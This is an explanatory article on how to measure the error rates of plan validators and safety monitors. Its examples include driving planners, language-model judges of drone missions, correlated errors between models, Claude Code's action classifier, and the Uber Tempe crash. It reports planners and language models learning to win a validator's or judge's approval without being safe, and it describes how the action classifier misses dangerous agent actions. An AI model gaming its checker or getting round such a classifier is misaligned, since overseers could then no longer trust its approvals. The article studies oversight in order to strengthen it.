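Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the driving network and the monitor together after every change, which they acknowledge is much more work than assessing each separately. The work also grows as the planner improves. To estimate a 5% miss rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 1,000 independent unsafe plans. If one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, collecting them takes ten million plans, or 278 hours of driving at ten plans a second. For a planner ten times as safe, it takes 2,780 hours. The actual times would be higher because successive plans resemble each other.

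Simulators can run many of these hours in parallel, but something other than the validator has to decide which of the approved plans were unsafe. Reusing the old planner's unsafe plans would take less work, but it would measure the validator's miss rate for the old planner rather than the one now in the car.

As an easier first check, developers can run the old and new planners through the same scenes and look for unsafe plans that the validator approves only from the new one. This would reveal the extra cyclist errors in update B without a precise estimate of coverage. They would need to replace the scenes from time to time to avoid choosing planners for their performance on those particular scenes.

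### A validator kept out of training

The other precaution is to keep one validator whose verdicts are never used to train the planner. Suppose the validator used for rewards approves 90% of the planner's trajectories before training and 99% afterwards, while the separate validator's approval rate falls from 88% to 85%. The planner has then probably learned to get the first validator's approval in ways that have little to do with safety.

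New scenes alone don't provide this protection. Lu and colleagues trained on 338 driving sequences and kept 100 for testing. Curious-VLA, another of the planners they trained, gained 1.33 points on the full set, which includes the training sequences, but only 0.15 on the 100 new ones. Testing on the new sequences therefore showed that most of the gain did not carry over. However, the test used the standard score, which still had both loopholes, so a trajectory that wandered between three and five seconds would have lost no points on new sequences either.

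A second validator requires labels, computing and engineering time, and ideally uses different data and a different type of model. To keep it separate, developers can't train the planner on its verdicts, which is a greater loss if it is the better of the two validators. It also loses some of its independence each time developers use it to choose between planner versions, because that choice favours planners whose errors it misses.

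Gupta and Joshi describe language models that were trained against one judge and produced answers that also fooled a stronger judge kept to evaluate their quality. Bringing a trusted checker into training can limit the damage, but it may have to be used often. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker at every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse took one at every second step. For a driving planner, the trusted checker might be a detailed simulation or a panel of human raters, both so slow that using them for half of all training steps would be expensive.

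If a developer can keep only one validator out of the planner's training, it should be the one that can reject trajectories in the car. Waymo uses a Critic for training and a separate onboard layer, which would fit this rule if the onboard layer did not also learn from the Critic.

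## Language models that check plans written by language models

A language model can write a drone mission as a short program that sends the drone to an address, has it hover there and brings it back to the depot. The program can run without an error message and still fly the drone into a building. Users word their requests in too many ways for engineers to write a rule for each one, so some developers also use a language model as the validator, sometimes the same model that wrote the plan.

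### AeroEval's checks before take-off

Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, put three stages between the model that writes a mission and the drone that flies it:

1. **Program.** Ordinary software checks the syntax and compares each command with the list of commands the drone supports. A language model then checks the order of the commands and whether the program covers the whole request. In a delivery mission, for example, it might find that the return to the depot is missing.
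2. **Simulation.** A physics simulator flies the mission and records the drone's positions and any events, such as the detection of a target.
3. **Trajectory.** The trajectory validator judges the recorded flight.

If a program fails, the planner receives a description of the error and a suggested correction. It then writes a new program, which has to pass every stage again. If none of the first 15 programs is approved, a person takes over.

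For simple navigation tasks with a known correct path, the trajectory validator calculates whether each waypoint is at most 2 metres off. Deliveries, surveys, inspections and searches have many acceptable paths, so a language model judges those flights. It receives the user's request, the program, the criteria, the recorded events, and written descriptions of the drone and its surroundings. The flight is recorded as a list of coordinates, with the direction the drone faced and how long it hovered at each point. The model has to infer from this text whether the drone flew through a building, because the current version has no geometry software to calculate it.

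By default, OpenAI's o3-mini writes the missions and judges them, with different instructions for each task. The team also used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a second set of missions and to act as a second judge.

The program checks and the trajectory validator catch different errors. With at most three rewrites per run, 44% of runs counted as successful with the program checks alone, 56% with the trajectory validator alone and 88% with both. With the program checks alone, the delivery drone hit a building in eight of ten runs. The paper defines a successful run as one in which both validators accept a program, so false approvals by the trajectory validator could inflate the success rates.

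### Fifteen labelled flights

Astu and colleagues compared the trajectory validator's verdicts with expert labels for 15 flights, of which the experts had rejected 12 and accepted three. The validator, running on o3-mini, approved all three good flights but also three of the 12 bad ones, a false approval rate of 25%. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 53%. The validator was right about 12 of the 15 flights, the same number as a program that rejected every flight would have been.

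The team had o3-mini judge each of the 15 flights three times from identical input, and it gave the same verdict every time for 14 of them (93%). Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each flight once and agreed with o3-mini on 13 of them (87%).

These figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat its own mistakes or share them with another model. The validator wrongly approved three flights, but its verdict varied on only one flight, so it presumably approved at least two of the bad flights every time. Gemini disagreed with o3-mini on only two flights, so it must have approved at least one of the same bad flights. That flight would still have passed if AeroEval had required approval from both models. Gemini could have been right on anywhere from 10 to 14 of the 15 flights, depending on which two the models disagreed about.

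Having a model repeat a judgement can expose random errors, and comparing it with a second model can expose errors that only one of them makes. Detecting an error that both models make every time requires knowing the right answer.

The 25% miss rate can't hold for every kind of mission either. In the radio tower inspections, the trajectory validator approved six of the 70 programs that passed the program checks. Even if all six approvals were wrong, the validator missed less than 9% of the bad flights. But an average of seven programs per run reached the validator, and each bad one was another chance for a false approval.

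Astu and colleagues conclude from the 25% figure that the language model "cannot serve as a standalone assurance mechanism", so they combine it with deterministic checks, rewriting, and human intervention in runs that never produce an accepted program. They also warn that if the same model writes and checks the plans, its errors in the two roles may be correlated.

The added protections are weak against false approvals. The deterministic checks test syntax and commands, so they can't detect a flight through a building. A person takes over only after repeated rejections, so a wrong approval doesn't bring one in. The team's three flights with a real drone were better protected because an expert reviewed each program before take-off. Software that calculated collisions and altitudes from the coordinates would probably help more than another language model, though a language model could still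 judge whether the flight did what the user asked. Somebody would first have to turn the written description of the surroundings into coordinates.

### GPT-4 as a judge of puzzles and plans

Doubts about using language models to validate plans go back to experiments with GPT-4. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) chose problems whose answers a short program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of actions that rearranges stacked blocks, where each action is possible only under certain conditions. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the familiar names with unrelated words.

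GPT-4 judged proposed solutions to all four:

| Task | Wrong solutions approved | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

GPT-4 had low false approval rates for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld because it rejected almost everything. It approved only 30 of the 500 colourings, and 25 of those were wrong. It was slightly more likely to approve a wrong colouring than a right one, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct.

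The team then let GPT-4 revise its answers for up to 15 rounds, using either GPT-4 itself or an exact checker to determine when to stop. In the version shown here, the exact checker's feedback indicated only whether the answer was right. The last column gives the results when GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times, without feedback, until the checker approved an answer.

| Problems solved | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Exact checker | Exact checker, no feedback |
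|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, three of the four results were worse than they would have been with the first answer. The judge rejected correct answers, and the model replaced them with wrong ones. An exact checker never rejects a correct answer, so extra attempts cannot make the result worse.

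Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from many guesses and a reliable verdict, and that explaining the errors mattered little. But in their own Blocksworld results, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. Sending a diagnosis back to the planner, as AeroEval does, may therefore be useful when the diagnosis is right.

An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), reported a far higher false approval rate. Its language-model validator approved 38 of 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. But these figures count only the final plan from each run, and a run ended when the validator approved a plan or after 15 rounds. They leave out invalid plans that the validator correctly rejected earlier in the run, so a validator with a much lower false approval rate per plan can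 still produce such a result. If a validator wrongly approves 18.6% of invalid plans and its errors are independent, it will approve at least one of 15 invalid plans about 95% of the time.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models write better plans, but that doesn't necessarily make them better validators. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal description of the task. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models had to act step by step and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. At least one of the four, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is a small, older model, so the results may understate what the strongest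 current models can do.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that adding a critic to a step-by-step agent did not improve its results. The models also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. A validator faces a similar problem when every candidate plan is bad and it has to reject them all. The paper also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

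The 2026 test measured how well models plan, not how well they judge plans, so it doesn't update GPT-4's two error rates. AeroEval's validator rejected none of the three good flights, whereas GPT-4 rejected nearly all good solutions on two of its four tasks, which is a small hint that judging has changed. Research on self-critique has continued with papers such as *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). GPT-4's results are best read as a warning to measure both error rates, since a current model's rates could be very different.

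### How often models make the same mistake

A developer worried about shared errors might take the planner from one company and the validator from another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different such models are, using hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

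| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with how developers built the models. Certain wrong options seem plausible to almost anyone. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

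Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, where each model's architecture is known, sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share about 5 points more of their errors on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on Helm. Choosing a validator from another company therefore removes some of the overlap in errors, though some may return if that validator is more accurate. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

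This measure doesn't directly give a validator's miss rate, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a validator answers each four-option question itself and approves the planner's answer if the two match. It gets 30% of all questions wrong, but 50% of those that the planner gets wrong, because some questions are hard for both. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the validator approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the planner's wrong answers. In a test with wrong answers picked at random, it would approve only 0.3 × 1/3 = 10%, so its dependence ratio would be 30% / 10% = 3.

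Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. The corrected measure, called CAPA, is

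κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that both models choose the same option if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two independent models. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has m options, then

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

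For example, two models that both give the correct one of ten options an average probability of 0.7 have an expected agreement of 0.49 + 0.09 / 9 = 0.50. If their observed agreement is 0.65, κ is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3. κ is 0 when the models agree no more than independent ones would, and its maximum is 1.

Goel's team then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Judges approved more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve more approvals. After the team controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained.

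In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If each model's written answers were as accurate as its multiple-choice answers, the judge approved at least 50% of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 32% of the Llama model's.

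Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study doesn't establish what causes the trend or whether it has continued. It also tested models only on multiple-choice questions, and models that share mistakes there may not misjudge the same plans.

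A software experiment complicates the advice to use a different model as the verifier. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them, then measured what share of 46 deliberately inserted faults different sets of tests detected. The builder's own tests found 85.1%, and tests from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also found 85.1%. Tests from the builder's model in a fresh conversation, without the builder's reasoning or tests, found 95.4%.

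However, Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have written weaker tests for these services. After the team corrected a defect in their test software, the Claude verifier would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. The study also provides no evidence about errors shared by builder and verifier, because the builder's own programs were all correct and every fault came from another source.

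### Claude Code's action classifier

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, includes a validator that people use every day. The agent runs commands on the user's computer, and in its original default mode it asks for permission first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It judges actions one at a time, before they run, and can block them.

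Auto mode allows reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project without a check. It sends shell commands, web requests, and changes elsewhere on the computer to the classifier, which Anthropic says runs on another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds everything else the agent writes so that the agent's justifications can't influence the classifier's decision. For instance, an agent trying to delete a server might claim that the server is its own. Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, such as file contents and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name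 or made it up.

Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when the inputs included the agent's messages and the tool output. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the same model looks at the action again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic gives these error rates:

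| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real actions) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step can only turn a block into an approval, so it reduces false rejections but adds false approvals. Anthropic accepts the added false approvals because an agent that stops at one in twelve harmless actions would be tiresome to use.

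Claude itself attempted the 52 real actions, and the classifier missed them three times as often as the synthetic leaks. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the dependence ratio may not be 3. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily allowed the agent to overwrite the project's history. Consent is probably unclear less often in the synthetic leaks. The set of 52 also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

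After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The system brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limit matters because an agent could otherwise keep trying variants of a dangerous action. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would have a 43% chance of missing at least one of three such attempts.

A different test can give a very different miss rate. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode allowed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 actions that stayed within it. Some of the missed actions never went to the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds of action that do. These numbers are second-hand, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification,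 so they are weaker evidence than a published data set would be.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, after giving the classifier more information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier facts about the surroundings, such as whether an upload's destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The added facts don't depend on the agent's account, so they inform the classifier without exposing it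 to the agent's arguments.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful engineers might do much better.

The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

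## How false approvals and false rejections are measured

A validator's miss rate depends on which unsafe plans its developers test it with, so an evaluation has to start with choosing those plans. For example, Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions but 5.7% of synthetic ones.

### Collecting the plans

To test the validator, developers need unsafe plans that the planner produced. They can run the planner through recorded or simulated scenes and keep every plan it proposes. The validator is switched off during these runs because it could keep the planner from reaching some dangerous situations. When only one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, developers can save time by concentrating on difficult scenes, but they then have to weight the results from each kind of scene by how often it occurs on the road.

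Evaluators also need unsafe plans that the current planner did not propose. They can take these from a different planner, or shift a safe trajectory sideways until it hits a cyclist. Such plans cover dangers that the current planner rarely creates but a later version might. Evaluators also use them to measure the independent miss rate, which they need to calculate the dependence ratio.

Developers should report miss rates separately for the planner's own unsafe plans and for made-up ones. If a validator misses 20 of its planner's 50 unsafe plans and 47 of 950 made-up ones, the pooled miss rate is 6.7%. But the car only drives its own planner's plans, and the validator misses 40% of the unsafe ones, compared with about 5% of the made-up ones. The dependence ratio is therefore about 8.

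### Labelling them without the validator

Reviewing only the plans that the validator rejected is quick because there are few of them. It shows how many rejections were correct, but it can't reveal false approvals. A random sample of approved plans hardly helps. In the earlier example of a million plans, only five of the roughly 998,900 approved plans were unsafe, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. Developers need an automatic label for every plan, for example from a slow, detailed simulation. People can then check the doubtful cases without seeing the validator's decision.

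The labelling program should not depend on the onboard scene description, or it will repeat the validator's mistakes. It can use data recorded after the car made its plan. A cyclist hidden behind a van at that moment may be in full view of the cameras a second later.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the measured miss rate when unsafe plans are rare. If the labels in the same example were wrong for one plan in 1,000, about 1,000 safe plans would be labelled unsafe, in addition to the 100 that really are. The validator would correctly approve nearly all of those 1,000, and its apparent miss rate would be 91% instead of 5%. Evaluators therefore have to recheck the plans labelled unsafe, whether or not the validator approved them.

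### Reporting both rates at several thresholds

The false-approval and false-rejection rates of a validator that outputs a probability depend on the threshold, so the rates at a single threshold are of little use for comparing it with another validator. The table shows two hypothetical validators.

| Safe plans rejected | Unsafe plans missed by A | Unsafe plans missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60% | 30% |
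| 0.1% | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 12% |

A is better in the lower two rows and would probably score higher on a measure that averages over all thresholds. But at ten plans a second, a validator that rejects 1% of safe plans would needlessly reject one about every ten seconds. A car could only use thresholds like those in the upper rows, where B is better. Developers also have to choose the threshold on one set of plans and measure the error rates on another, because a threshold chosen on the test plans will suit those plans unusually well.

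These results are open-loop, meaning that the test does not act on the validator's verdicts. In the car, a rejection triggers the fallback, the scene changes, and the planner proposes a new trajectory from a different position. Developers therefore finish by testing the planner, validator and fallback together in closed loop. They run each scenario twice from the same starting point, with and without the validator, and compare the outcomes.

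### When nobody drives the rejected plan

On the road, a false approval can lead to a visible crash or near-miss. A false rejection can't be detected this way, because the log contains only the outcome of the fallback that replaced the rejected plan. Suppose the validator rejects a plan to pull out from behind a van, so the car waits and a cyclist rides past. Nobody learns whether the car would have hit her. She might have braked, or there might have been more room than the validator calculated.

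Developers can simulate the rejected plan from the recorded scene. The result depends on how the simulated cyclist behaves, so a single run is not enough. If they simulate 100 plausible cyclists and the car hits 12 of them, the plan carried a risk of about 12%, far above a threshold of 0.1%. The veto was right, even though 88 of the 100 runs had no collision. Similarly, an approved plan that ended well may have been too risky to approve.

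Developers can also have the validator log its verdicts without acting on them. Terrosi's team did this in simulation until two seconds before each crash. On a real road, a safety driver watches while the car carries out every plan, including those the validator would have blocked. At the error rates in the earlier example, 28 hours of driving would produce about 1,000 false rejections, enough for a first estimate of their rate, but only five false approvals.

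This method also misses the outcomes of the most dangerous plans, because a good safety driver takes over before a collision. Ignoring a veto also takes the car into situations that an active validator would have kept it out of, so later verdicts may not represent normal operation. If a person drives the car while the planner and validator run in the background, none of the plans are carried out, and every outcome has to be simulated.

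### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

For the comparison with and without a checker, Guerin and colleagues define three measures. Applied to a plan validator, with S as the average safety score over all test scenarios and M as the average score for getting the job done, they are

safety gain = S(with validator) − S(without validator)

residual hazard = S(perfect planner) − S(with validator)

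availability cost = M(without validator) − M(with validator)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the planner on its own.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 simulated trips, the planner alone crashes in 20 and arrives on time in the other 980. The validator prevents 15 of the 20 crashes, and those cars still arrive on time. But it also brakes needlessly, causing two cars that would have arrived safely to be hit from behind and 58 others to arrive late.

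| | Without validator | With validator |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 7 |
| Arrivals on time | 980 | 935 |

If a trip without a crash scores 1 for safety and an on-time arrival scores 1 for completing the job, the safety gain is 0.993 − 0.980 = 0.013, the residual hazard is 0.007, and the availability cost is 0.045. The validator rejected 75% of the dangerous trips but removed only 65% of the hazard, because two of its false rejections caused crashes.

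The safety gain also depends on the planner. If a better planner crashed in only two of 1,000 trips, the same validator would prevent one or two crashes and might still cause two, so it could make the car less safe. This is another reason to measure again after every planner update.

Guerin's team used a simulated car to show how much the choice of test matters. The car had to stop for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and a monitor stopped it if the camera image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The team disturbed the images with smoke, sun flare, rain and other faults in 53 runs of 220 frames each, and scored the monitor in two ways.

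| What the score counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Crashes and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. In the closed loop, it prevented half of the crashes but cut driving time by 80%. The first alarm ended the run, and a false alarm rate of 6.5% amounts to about 14 false alarms in 220 frames.

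The 80% is partly due to that rule, because a real car could drive on after a needless stop. The simulation also favored the monitor, because the car stopped instantly whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

In another of their tests, a drone that had lost its position had to choose somewhere to land, and a monitor could veto each proposed landing zone. If it vetoed every zone, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored zone by zone, but only about a third when scored by where the drone came down, because vetoing a good zone sometimes left no safe alternative. On some images, the monitor reduced safety.

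### LARC and the robot arm

Both error rates are easier to measure for a robot arm among fixed obstacles, because a program can check each movement against the known shapes of the arm and the obstacles. *LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker for this case. The checker, called lazy adaptive reachability certification (LARC), uses geometry instead of a trained network and works with any planner that outputs joint positions and speeds.

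The usual check tests the arm at a series of moments, so the elbow can hit a shelf between two of them. LARC covers the time in between. For an interval that extends h seconds either side of its midpoint, it takes the position of each arm segment at the midpoint and enlarges the segment on all sides by

b = h (a₁ω₁ + a₂ω₂ + … + aₙωₙ)

where ωⱼ is the highest speed of joint j during the interval and aⱼ is a limit on how far any point of the segment lies from that joint's axis. The sum runs over the joints between the base and the segment. No point can travel further than b in h seconds, so the enlarged segment contains every position the real one passes through. If all the enlarged segments stay more than 10 millimetres from every obstacle, the interval passes. Otherwise, LARC splits it in half and tests each half, up to nine times, and it certifies the trajectory only if every piece passes.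 Feng and colleagues prove that a certified trajectory keeps its distance, provided that the obstacles don't move and that the simplified shapes enclose the real arm.

The test of LARC used 80 pairs of start and goal positions in four simulated scenes. For each pair, a standard planner produced one trajectory, and a second trajectory moved the arm directly to the goal without regard to obstacles. A separate collision program supplied the labels by checking 158,051 positions along the 160 trajectories, using the detailed shape of the arm rather than LARC's simplified one.

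| | Planner's trajectories | Made-up trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Found to collide | 0 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Colliding, but certified | none to test | 0 of 21 |
| Apparently clear, but not certified | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 5 of 59 (8.5%) |

LARC certified none of the 21 colliding trajectories and refused 27 of the 139 that appeared clear, or 19.4%. It refused the planner's clear trajectories about three times as often as the made-up ones. One likely reason is that the planner's paths pass close to the obstacles they avoid, whereas a direct path tends to be clear only if nothing is near it. The refusal rate also varied by scene, from 0 of 40 in the open scene to 12 of 32 in one where the arm had to reach through a window.

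All 21 collisions came from made-up trajectories, so the test contains no evidence about unsafe plans from the planner. The team had rechecked the planner's trajectories before the test and discarded four that failed, which might have been the most informative.

Some of the 27 refusals may have been correct. The collision program checked only for contact, while LARC requires a gap of 10 millimetres. LARC should therefore refuse a trajectory that passes 6 millimetres from a shelf, but the program would label it clear. The program could also have labelled a colliding trajectory as clear, because it tested separate moments and would miss a brief contact between them.

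LARC gave the same verdicts on all 160 trajectories as a version that always divides the movement into 512 intervals, and it took a median of 82 milliseconds instead of 801. This agreement does not show that the verdicts are right, because both versions use the same enlarged shapes. More computation reduces false rejections for this kind of checker. A version with only 16 intervals certified 70 trajectories instead of 112, so it rejected at least 69 of the 139 clear ones.

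### What a small sample allows

No false approvals in 21 attempts does not mean a rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the trajectories are independent, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, that is 13.3%. A checker that certified one colliding trajectory in eight would pass this test about 6% of the time. LARC's proof is much stronger evidence than the 21 trajectories, which mainly test whether the team programmed the checker correctly. A trained validator has no such proof, so its developers must rely on the count alone.

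When a test finds errors, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true error rate starts at the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many errors as the test found. It ends at the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer.

| Result | Measured rate | Compatible true rates (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding arm trajectories certified: 0 of 21 | 0% | up to 13% |
| Clear arm trajectories refused: 27 of 139 | 19% | 13% to 27% |
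| Bad drone flights approved: 3 of 12 | 25% | 5% to 57% |
| Good drone flights rejected: 0 of 3 | 0% | up to 63% |

Astu and colleagues tested AeroEval's trajectory validator on the drone flights. Based on its three misses, a common approximation (the Wilson interval) puts the miss rate between 9% and 53%, and the exact method gives a slightly wider range. The validator accepted all three good flights, but this is even weaker evidence, because a validator that rejected more than half of all good flights could still have accepted these three.

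A validator must catch all 59 of 59 unsafe plans, or at least 92 of 93, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. For a rate below 1%, it must catch all 299 of 299. The calculation assumes that the dangers are independent, so thirty nearly identical plans to pull out in front of the same cyclist count as roughly one. It also assumes that the test plans resemble the ones the validator will judge in use, so a larger sample of made-up collisions would narrow the range for LARC but provide no information about its planner.

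### The Tempe crash

False rejections can cause harm even when no needless stop leads to a crash, because engineers may weaken or disconnect a checker that brakes too often. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes two braking functions that could have intervened, one in Uber's driving software and the other the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking.

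Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was going 43 miles an hour (70 km/h).

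The car did not brake at that point. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact.

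After the delay, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour (63 km/h).

The speeds in the NTSB's timeline allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect on impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. The same braking one second later, with only about 3.5 metres left, would have reduced it to about 60 km/h.

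But removing the delay alone would not have achieved this. Uber's software could brake only for collisions it could still prevent, and it could increase the braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. With that limit, the car would still have been travelling at about 56 km/h even if it had started braking at once. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can only make a collision less severe.

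The Volvo's own system could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, writes that Uber gave a different reason, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report therefore links the one-second delay to false alarms, but does not link the Volvo system's disconnection to them.

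Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, the result suggests that the car had a checker that might have saved her life.

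Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many followed an unnecessary stop. Herzberg's death also had causes other than the braking design. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the operator's distraction, and that the company rarely checked what its operators were doing.

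### False-activation tests in the US braking rule

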